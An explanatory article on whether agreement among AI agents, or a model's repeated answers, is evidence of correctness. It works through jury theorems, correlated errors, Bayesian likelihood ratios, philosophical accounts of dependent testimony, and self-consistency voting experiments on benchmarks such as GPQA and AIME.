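# Does agreement among AI agents show that what they say is correct?

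## What counts as agreement among AI agents?

AI agents agree when two or more of them give the same answer to a question or accept the same claim. Much software now relies on such agreement. Some programs put one question to several AI models and compare the replies, some use panels of models to grade other models' work, and some have agents review drafts before a person reads them. Most of these systems treat agreement as evidence that an answer is correct. Whether it is good evidence depends on how the agents came to agree, which can happen in several quite different ways.

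### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large amount of writing, much of it from the internet, by adjusting it whenever it predicts the next word badly. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a model that has only been through this stage is not inherently good at answering questions, and further training turns it into a usable assistant. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters.

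At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random choice, called sampling, is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose that after the words "the bridge opened in" a model gives 1931 a probability of 70% and 1932 a probability of 20% (treating a year as one token, for simplicity). About seven runs in ten will produce 1931, and two will produce 1932. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

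Even at a temperature of zero, a model sometimes gives different answers to identical questions. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, attributes this mostly to changes in how busy the server is. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round numbers, adding the same ones in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

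Either way, a model's repeated answers are all drawn from much the same set of probabilities, so asking again reveals more about those probabilities but adds no new information about the bridge.

A language model becomes an agent when someone sets it to work on a task, alone or with others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the word more narrowly, for a model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser and observes the outcome. The broader sense suits the subject of agreement better, because a model that only reads a draft and votes on it can also agree with others. Several agents may run on the same trained model, each with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation, so agreement among three agents may not be agreement among three models.

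### Four ways to agree about a bridge

In a hypothetical case, three AI agents review a draft encyclopedia entry that says a bridge opened in 1931. All three approve the sentence, and the editor sees three approvals out of three. The agents could have arrived at this result in at least four different ways.

The three agents may all run on one model, in which case the model has in effect repeated itself. Repetition does carry some information. If the editor asked this model for the year ten times and got 1929, 1931, 1934 and 1938 in no particular pattern, the model would be guessing. Getting 1931 every time makes that kind of guessing less likely. But if the model learned a wrong date in training, every copy will repeat the error. Giving the copies different job titles, such as "historian" and "fact-checker", may change what they attend to, but they still have the same training.

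Alternatively, the editor asked three different models separately when the bridge opened, without showing any of them the draft. Two models guessing blindly and independently among twenty plausible years would match only one time in twenty, so if all three answer 1931, there is probably a common reason. The obvious one is that the bridge did open in 1931, but all three models may instead have learned the date from one popular website that got it wrong. Models from different companies train on much of the same internet, and some train directly on another model's output, a technique that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls distillation. Separate answers can therefore expose a mistake that only one model makes, but they can't rule out a mistake that all the models inherited. The jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, gives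 conditions under which separate votes add up to near-certainty, but inherited mistakes violate those conditions.

In another version, two agents said 1931 and the third said 1933, but the third switched to 1931 after seeing the other two answers. Agreement reached after agents have seen one another's answers is consensus. The tally is the same whatever made the third agent switch, but the worth of the consensus depends on the reason. If one of the others had pointed out that 1933 was the year the bridge reopened after repairs, the group knows something it didn't know before. If the third agent switched only because the other two disagreed with it, its vote copies theirs and adds nothing.

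Reid and colleagues use the term "false consensus" for a group that settles on a wrong conclusion and reinforces it. They say this can happen because agents that share a model or a training background tend to share its errors, and because agents shift towards whatever position the others appear to hold. They link this shift to how developers train models to be agreeable to users. One remedy they list is blind voting, in which each agent commits to an answer before seeing the others' answers. The editor can then look at the first round of answers as well as the last. Structured debate goes further by having agents argue for their answers.

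The last possibility, and the one the example most naturally suggests, is that each agent reviewed a finished sentence with the year already in it. Approving a year is easier than supplying one, since a reviewer that knows nothing about the bridge can find nothing wrong with 1931 and approve it. An approval also doesn't show what the reviewer examined. If the entry has forty sentences, a single "approved" at the bottom may follow a close check of all of them or of none in particular. But a reviewer has the whole text in front of it and may notice that a later paragraph has trams crossing the bridge in 1928, a contradiction that separate agents asked only about the date would miss.

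These histories can overlap. Three copies of one model might review the same draft, with the second and third able to read the earlier verdicts, and the screen would still show three out of three. To judge how well the tally supports the verdict, the editor has to know which models took part, what each was shown before it answered, and what it was asked to judge.

The editor should also find out whether any of the agents looked the date up. An agent that opens a newspaper report of the opening ceremony has made an external check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on what the agents think. The report is then the evidence for the date, so one agent that has read it gives the editor better evidence than three that haven't. If all three agents read the same web page, they have only one source.

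### Testing agreement against known answers

Researchers can measure how often agreement is right only by using questions whose correct answers they know from a source other than the agents being tested. These answers, called the ground truth, can come from an examiner's answer key, a measurement or the judgement of human experts. *NepPlural* (2026), for instance, has models sort comments about Nepali migration by the kind of persona each comment expresses. It scores every model against labels from human annotators and discusses the comparison under the heading "Agreement Is Not Validity".

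Agreement can be measured without an answer key, but accuracy, the share of questions an agent gets right, cannot. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) distinguishes three figures for each question. To see why, suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 50 times, choosing B 40 times and C 10 times, and the correct answer is C.

- Its self-consistency, the share of answers that match its most common one, is 40/50, or 0.8.
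- Its sample accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is 10/50, or 0.2.
- Its majority vote, the answer given most often, is B, which is wrong.

If the key had listed B, the self-consistency would still be 0.8, because it is calculated only by comparing the answers with one another.

Suppose agents X and Y answer 100 questions and give the same answer on 80 of them. Of those 80 shared answers, 72 are correct. On the other 20 questions, X is right 8 times. X is therefore right on 80% of all the questions, 90% of those where Y agrees with it and 40% of those where Y doesn't. Agreement is informative in this example because X is more likely to be right when Y agrees. But there are also eight cases of false agreement, where both agents give the same wrong answer, and someone who knows only that the agents agree can't tell these from the 72 correct answers.

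The comparison with X's overall accuracy is easy to forget. If X had been right on 90% of all the questions and also on 90% of those where Y agreed, it would be true that "they're right nine times in ten when they agree", but X's answers would be no more likely to be correct when Y agreed than they were overall.

Five sets of questions turn up again and again in this research.

- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, written so that a web search does not easily settle them. Many experiments use a subset called GPQA Diamond.
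- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice test of 57 tasks across the humanities, social sciences, hard sciences and other fields, at levels from elementary to professional.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), contains 12,500 problems from high school competitions, each with a single final answer that a program can match against the key.
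- Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote in order to defeat the AI models of 2024 and early 2025.

The format of the answers affects how much a match means. On a four-option test such as GPQA, two agents choosing at random will agree a quarter of the time. A single model's self-consistency can't fall below 0.25 on such a test, because one of the four letters must get at least a quarter of the votes. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, two agents choosing at random would agree once in a thousand tries, so 60% agreement means more there than on GPQA. Agreement is harder to measure in prose, because someone, often another language model, has to decide whether "opened in 1931" and "completed in the early thirties" are the same answer.

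Answer keys have weaknesses too. Ding suspects that a minority of GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, in which case agents that agree on the right answer can all be marked wrong. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data. Students gathered the MMLU questions from free online sources, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this kind of contamination among the problems with current testing. Two models that have memorised an answer key will agree and be right, but the researcher will learn little about how they would do on unfamiliar questions, such as one about an obscure bridge.

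### Why people rely on it anyway

People rely on agreement among AI agents mostly because checking a claim directly takes much more effort. Checking the date of a bridge properly might require a trip to a local archive, while asking a second model takes almost no effort. Reid and colleagues note that computer code suits agents unusually well because programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. In law, somebody qualified has to read the result. Most writing is closer to law than to code in this respect, and there is no answer key for an encyclopedia entry that nobody has written before.

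Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model to check the first, because a model's own confidence is least useful when it is confidently wrong. They measure disagreement by how improbable the first model's answer is according to the second. The second model only has to read the answer once and doesn't generate any text. The check needs no answers labeled as correct or incorrect, and a company can add it to software it already runs.

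Such software now uses agreement in several ways, as Ding describes. A system may send a question to a cheap model first and pass it to a more expensive one only if the cheap model's repeated answers disagree. It may stop sampling answers once enough of them match, or decline to answer when they vary widely. Companies also use panels of language models to grade the output of other AI systems, and treat a verdict the panel shares as sound.

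In March 2026, Microsoft added two modes to its research agent, Researcher, which are described in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Council, a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a full report on the same question, and a third model, acting as judge, summarises where these separate answers agree and differ. In Critique, one model writes a draft and a second reviews and improves it, so agreement takes the form of a reviewer's approval. Microsoft tells users that Council's comparison will let them choose between the reports "with higher confidence".

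The AI company xAI sells a system in which agents confer before answering. In the test version described in xAI's *Multi Agent*, a customer can have 4 or 16 agents discuss a question, and a leader agent then combines their findings into one answer. By default, the customer sees that answer and a list of the tools the leader used, but not the other agents' reasoning or outputs. Someone who asked about the bridge would get a single date and couldn't tell whether all the agents had started from 1931 or most of them had changed their answers during the discussion.

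## How much should agreement raise confidence in an answer?

Agreement supports an answer only to the extent that agents are likelier to agree on it when it is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

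The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. An editor who thinks a draft's date for a bridge is as likely to be right as wrong starts with odds of 1 to 1. If an agent approves 80% of correct dates and 20% of incorrect ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the editor's odds by 4 gives 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the agent approves 95% of dates whether or not they are correct, the ratio is 1 and its approval leaves the odds unchanged.

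When the agents' errors are independent, their ratios multiply. Three approvals with a ratio of 4 each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability from 50% to 64/65, about 98.5%. The result also depends on the starting probability. Suppose an old photograph seems to show the finished bridge in 1925, so the editor gives 1931 only a 5% chance (1 to 19). The same three approvals then bring the odds to 64 to 19, or 77%.

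Most of the problems with relying on agreement come from that multiplication, which is valid only if one agent being wrong on a question doesn't make another agent more likely to be wrong on it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a group rests on the same assumption. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered people voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his result. If every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%.

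Three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions will produce these results:

- All three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of questions.
- Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%.
- Exactly one is right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 9.6%.
- None is right on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

The majority of three agents is right on 89.6% of questions. All three agree on 52% of questions (51.2% where they are right and 0.8% where they are wrong), so a unanimous answer is right 51.2/52 = 98.5% of the time. A two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. With five agents the majority is right on 94.2% of questions, and with eleven on 98.8%.

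Each condition matters. If the agents are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a larger group does worse still. Unequal accuracy can also be a problem. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, all independently, the majority is right on 79.2% of questions, so the editor would do better to ask the best agent alone.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents aren't necessarily independent just because they can't see one another's answers. Secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes can still share a cause, such as misleading evidence that every voter has seen, a way of thinking that they all learned or, for AI models, the same faulty website.

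### A misconception that every agent shares

Suppose that on one question in ten, all the agents share a misconception and answer wrongly, while their errors on the other nine are independent. To keep each agent's overall accuracy at 80%, its accuracy on the other nine must be 8/9, or about 88.9%, because 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Testing the agents one at a time would not distinguish them from the independent agents above.

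For three agents the calculation goes like this:

- All three are right on 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2% of questions.
- All three are wrong on the 10% with the misconception, plus 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.1% where they happen to slip together, or 10.1%.
- A unanimous answer is therefore right 63.2/(63.2 + 10.1) = 86.2% of the time.

So the failure rate of a unanimous answer rises from 1.5% to almost 14%, although no agent has become less accurate. In this case, adding agents makes a unanimous answer less reliable. Out of 1,000 questions, ten agents will all be right on about 277 (900 × (8/9)¹⁰) and all be wrong on the 100 with the misconception. Their unanimous answer is right about 277 times in 377, or 73.5%.

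| Agents, all giving the same answer | Right, if errors are independent | Right, if all share a misconception on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 73.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 46.0% |

The decline occurs because larger groups are less often unanimous on ordinary questions but are still unanimous on every misconception question. Each agent is right on eight in nine ordinary questions, so ten agents are all right on only 31% of them. As the group grows, a larger share of its unanimous answers therefore comes from misconceptions, and with twenty agents the share is more than half.

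Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out several cases of this kind. In one, a laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay, to see whether the pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first five positive results raise the probability that the pot is British to about 95%, but further positives lower it. By the same figures, it is about 62% after twenty positives in a row, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have produced a few negatives by then.

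Gunn and colleagues then modelled police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with human witnesses. In those experiments, 48% of witnesses fail to pick out the culprit when he is present, and about 13% pick the suspect when he is innocent. If one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. If only one in 10,000 is that bad, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had found guilty. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges, and in the line-up model 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above 50%.

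Some disagreement can raise confidence in the majority's answer. With three agents and the shared misconception, a two-to-one majority is right 88.9% of the time, more often than a unanimous three, because a split shows that the misconception did not affect the answers. This holds only if the misconception always affects every agent. If it usually affected two out of three, a split would prove very little, and the dissenter might well be right.

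How far the reliability of unanimity falls also varies from case to case. In the pot example it settles at 50%, since the doctored pots are as likely to be Italian as British. Gunn and colleagues note that if the test kept even a little accuracy on doctored pots, enough further positives would push the probability back up. The fall is also steep only if the agents often make mistakes on ordinary questions. If they were right on 99% of those, a unanimous answer from ten agents would be right about 89% of the time, the same as one agent's answer. So with very capable agents, extra agreement is more likely to add nothing than to make the answer much less reliable.

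A majority vote has the same problem. In this example, the majority can be right on at most 90% of questions, however large the group, because nobody votes for the right answer on the other 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general form of this limit for voters whose votes are independent given their shared circumstances. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that those circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

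The entry also explains why Condorcet's theorem is hard to repair. One can apply its conditions separately to each kind of question. In the example, this restores independence, since the agents' errors are unrelated within the ordinary questions. But the theorem then also requires every agent to be right more than half the time on each kind of question, and the agents are never right on the misconception questions. Taking more shared influences into account can make the voters independent, but it also makes it more likely that some of those influences mislead most of them.

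### When there are many ways to be wrong

Agreement between two agents is stronger evidence that their answer is correct when the question has many possible answers. If both agents are wrong on a yes/no question, they must give the same answer, but with more options they can give different wrong answers.

When a question has many possible wrong answers, agreement between independent agents can be nearly conclusive evidence, even if each agent is usually wrong. Suppose two independent agents are each right 40% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the alternatives. Both are right on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of questions, and both are wrong on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If there is only one wrong answer, they agree whenever both are wrong, so matching answers are right 16/(16 + 36) = 31% of the time. With three wrong answers, as on the science test GPQA, they agree on only a third of that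 36%, and matching answers are right 57% of the time. With 999 wrong answers, as on the mathematics competition AIME, matching answers would be right 99.8% of the time.

Errors on real questions are seldom spread so evenly. A dropped minus sign or a popular myth will lead many agents to the same wrong answer. If half of each agent's errors on the AIME question were the same wrong number, matching answers would be right only 64% of the time. If nine in ten were, matching answers would be right 35% of the time, close to the yes/no case. How much agreement should raise confidence therefore depends less on how many answers are possible than on how many agents actually give when they are wrong.

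Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, give a threshold share of the votes above which an answer must be correct. It depends on how spread out the errors are, measured by a number L such that the most popular wrong answer gets at most 1/L of the wrong votes. L is 2 if the wrong votes split equally between two answers, and 1 if they all go to one. The most popular wrong answer therefore can't have more than 1/L of all the votes, so the threshold is 1/L. A share above one half is enough when L is 2, but no share is enough when L is 1.

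The estimates of L come from a test in which a program drew the same data as a chart in eight styles, and a model that can read images answered a question about each version. The right answers were known because the charts were drawn from known data. On the questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median value of L was between 1.33 and 1.50 for the three models, which puts the threshold between 67% and 75%. Because these are medians, half of those questions had more concentrated errors and therefore a higher safe threshold. Measuring L also requires an answer key, so a user with new questions has to assume that errors on them spread out about as much as they did on the test.

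### Two agents that accept the same false claim

When a group of agents reviews text, each agent approves or rejects each claim. How often two agents approve the same false claim depends on how often each approves false claims and how much their errors overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the exact relationship.

Consider only false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that the two agents accept. Score each agent 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both accept, so the average of the product is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score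 that is 1 with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent. Everything after the plus sign comes from correlation between the errors.

The error rates alone also set limits. Both agents can't accept a false claim more often than the more careful one does, so FA is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. At the other end, if the agents accept 60% and 70% of false claims, the two sets must overlap by at least 30%, because together they can't cover more than 100%. In general:

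max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Gorbett and colleagues use the example of two agents, one that accepts 10% of false claims and a more careful one that accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both agents accept 0.5% of false claims. If the less careful agent accepts every false claim that the careful one does, both accept 5%, the maximum possible. The rate of false agreement can therefore vary tenfold for the same two accuracy scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, both agents would accept 2.5% of false claims. The less careful agent would then catch only about half of the careful agent's errors, compared with nine in ten if the errors were independent.

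Suppose both agents approve the same 90% of true claims. By Bayes' rule, their joint approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.005 = 180 if their errors are independent, by about 37 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and by 18 if the correlation is at its maximum. The careful agent's approval alone would multiply the odds by at least 18, so at the maximum correlation the second agent's approval adds no evidence that the claim is true.

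The formula also shows why an editor shouldn't choose a second agent only because it differs from the first. If the editor replaces the careful agent with one that accepts 20% of false claims but has a correlation of only 0.1 with its partner, false agreement rises from 2.5% to 3.2%, because the new agent's extra errors outweigh the benefit of the lower correlation. Using the formula requires knowing which claims are false, but without an answer key, an editor can still use pairs of contradictory claims to calculate a minimum for false agreement.

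### What ten correlated votes are worth

For larger groups, researchers often summarise correlation as an effective number of votes. If k agents have an average error correlation of φ between pairs, that number is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from comparing how much the averages of independent and correlated votes vary by chance. If each vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. For k votes with correlation φ between each pair, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting these variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes. When φ is 0 it equals k, and when φ is 1 it equals 1. As k grows it approaches 1/φ, so a group with a correlation of 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an effective number of about two for nine AI judges.

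In the shared-misconception example, any two agents are both wrong on 11.1% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is (0.111 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.444. Ten such agents have an effective number of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.444), or 2.

The ten unanimous agents are less convincing than two independent agents that agree. Two independent agents with 80% accuracy are right 94.1% of the time when they agree, while the ten were right 73.5% of the time. The effective number describes how much an average fluctuates, but it does not determine how often a majority is right, how far to trust a unanimous answer, or how often every agent is wrong.

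An average correlation can also hide the structure of a group. Suppose five of ten agents are exact copies of one model and the other five are independent of it and of each other. The average correlation is 0.22, and the effective number of independent votes is 3.3. That is fair if every agent's vote counts equally, but an editor who noticed the copies and counted them as one vote would have six independent votes.

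### Questions that every agent gets wrong

The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions on which no agent has the right answer. It limits every method that ends by picking one of the agents' answers, such as a majority vote or a program that sends each question to whichever model seems best suited to it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that none of these methods can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions, because when every available answer is wrong, so is the one chosen. Picking among answers can therefore improve on the best single agent by at most that agent's error rate minus β. This limit doesn't apply to methods that build a new answer from parts of the others.

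A majority vote may fall well short of this ceiling. If three independent agents are each 80% accurate, all three are wrong on 0.8% of questions, so the ceiling is 99.2%, but the majority is right on only 89.6%. On the remaining 9.6% of questions, one agent is right but the other two outvote it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, try to recover such outvoted correct answers by comparing the agents' reasoning at the point where it diverges.

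Nobody can work out the all-wrong rate of three or more agents from their accuracies and the correlations between pairs. Chen proves this with a small example. Three agents answer yes/no questions, each is wrong half the time, and each pair is independent, meaning that any two agents are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. Here are three groups that fit this description, with the results for eight questions:

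| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Exactly two wrong | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All-wrong rate | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The errors in the middle rows are shared equally among the agents. In Group A, exactly two agents miss each of six questions, so each agent is wrong on four of the eight questions, and any pair is wrong together on two, or a quarter. In Group C, each agent is the only one wrong on two questions, and all three are wrong on two more. Each agent is therefore again wrong on four, and any pair is wrong together on two. In Group B, the agents' errors are fully independent, so all three are wrong on 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the questions.

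In every group, each pairwise correlation is zero and the effective number of votes is three, yet a unanimous answer is always right in Group A, right half the time in Group B and always wrong in Group C. For majority votes the order is reversed, with two of eight questions right in Group A, four in Group B and six in Group C, so voting works best in the group with the lowest ceiling. Real agents are unlikely to fail in such neat patterns, but the example shows that no formula can derive the reliability of a unanimous answer from pairwise correlations alone.

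Chen recommends directly counting the questions that every agent gets wrong, using a set with known answers. Such questions can be rare, so the set has to be fairly large. If none turn up among 100 questions, the true rate could still be about 3%. The rate also varies with the kind of task, and Chen measured higher rates for open-ended questions than for multiple choice.

### When a dependent opinion still counts

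Philosophers came to the same problem by asking what a novice should make of experts who agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but someone who has heard the guru gains nothing by polling the followers. Goldman shows why by writing the likelihood ratio for two people, X and Y, as a product. The ratio for X's belief comes first, and it is multiplied by:

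(probability that Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is true) / (probability that Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. The fraction is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't prove that Y is judging independently.

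Y's belief adds some support to X's claim if Y is even slightly more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This condition is weaker than full independence, and Goldman describes two ways to meet it. Y may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or Y may listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and accept the claim only after answering them.

An AI reviewer that sees another agent's draft can meet the condition in that second way. Suppose the writer's date for the bridge has an 80% chance of being right. If the reviewer approves 95% of the writer's correct dates and 90% of its wrong ones, approval raises that probability to just under 81%. If the reviewer approves only 40% of the wrong ones, approval raises it to about 90%. Both reviewers depend on the draft, but the second one's approval is stronger evidence because it rejects more of the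 wrong dates.

Goldman thinks the number of experts who agree can matter, but a novice needs some reason to think the extra experts would have noticed an error. When experts are divided, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

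*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply in Episteme, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless. They can have value when people choose carefully whom to follow. If ten people each examined a historian's record before deciding to rely on her, their number is evidence that she is reliable, even if none of them checked the date she gives for an event. Goldman's fraction equals 1 only for a novice who already knows that Y would follow X no matter what.

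Another proposal, from *Belief dependence* (2019), is that when someone could have predicted with certainty that a group of thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone. This fits copies of a model that always return the same answer. But unpredictable agreement may still add no evidence, as when a reviewer approves answers at random.

Jennifer Lackey pressed the objection further in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). Someone who learns a claim from another person may also watch for signs that it is false and take responsibility for believing it. When several people rely on one source in this critical way, their agreement can be stronger evidence than one person's belief, so a common source is not by itself a reason to count them as one person. Her argument leaves open how much a particular group's scrutiny is worth, which one can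 learn only by seeing how often its members reject false claims.

Agreement on a single claim is the simplest case of coherence, which is when statements fit together and support one another. For example, an encyclopedia might say that a bridge opened in 1931, that a tram line began crossing it that year, and that the mayor who cut the ribbon took office in 1930. In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson argued that coherence can't make statements credible if none of them has any credibility on its own. If independent witnesses are each as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, every likelihood ratio is 1 and so is their product, which means the witnesses' agreement shouldn't raise confidence in the claim.

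He also proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had reached a similar result in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, which of two sets of statements is more probable can depend on how reliable the sources are. An editor comparing two versions of the bridge's history therefore can't assume that the one whose parts fit together better is more likely to be true without knowing something about how reliable the writers are.

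## If one model keeps giving the same answer, is it right?

An answer that a model repeats is usually more likely to be right than one that changes from run to run, but experiments show that models also repeat many of their mistakes.

### Voting among a model's own answers

The standard way to use repetition is self-consistency, a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced at Google. It has four steps:

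1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a final answer.
2. Sample many responses to the same question. Wang and colleagues used 40.
3. Set the reasoning aside and count the final answers.
4. Return the most common answer, and read its share of the total as a measure of confidence.

One of Wang and colleagues' test questions asks how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. When the model always picked the most likely next token, it subtracted only the 20 and answered 40 miles. Two sampled responses gave the correct answer of 25 miles. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues expected this pattern to be common, with sound reasoning reaching the same answer by different routes and mistakes leading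 to different answers.

On a test of school arithmetic problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. Unlike earlier methods, voting didn't require training a second model to pick out correct solutions. Wang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the vote were more often right, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

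### Why voting can make a wrong answer more likely

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. This corrects occasional mistakes but, as with Condorcet's voters, lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is the most likely. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote among 25 samples will be right only about 15% of the time.

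*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single answer, a vote among 64 samples lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, both small, older models. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting eliminated occasional right answers on many questions, but it raised the chance of being right by more on the fewer questions where it helped. Some of the losses may be trivial, since a drop from 2% to zero on a question counts as a loss.

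Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to vote. If at least 75% of the first eight answers matched, the program accepted the most common one, and otherwise it took the full 64 samples. This saved about a third of the samples but didn't improve accuracy.

### An audit of 265,000 answers

Ding ran a larger test of agreement as a measure of confidence. In it, 53 students on a graduate computer science course put questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They collected 50 answers each time, producing 5,300 sets, or 265,000 answers in all. Several students often ran the same question with their own prompts, so Ding could check whether an error persisted when the prompt changed.

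Ding measured the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was correct. This correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and rises towards 1 when answers with more agreement are more reliably correct. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompting style and test. The relationship was real but weak, and it was stronger on AIME than on GPQA, which allows far fewer different wrong answers.

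The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but they weren't more accurate. These are the GPQA results for GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions (the last row is calculated from the others):

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer right, all sets | 52% | 48% |
| Sets with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
| Majority right when agreement was at least 80% | 64% | 52% |
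| Majority right when agreement was lower | about 32% | about 35% |

When at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers matched, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement that high multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.2 for GPT-4.1, compared with 1.6 for the smaller model. Ding suggests that the later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the audit did not test this.

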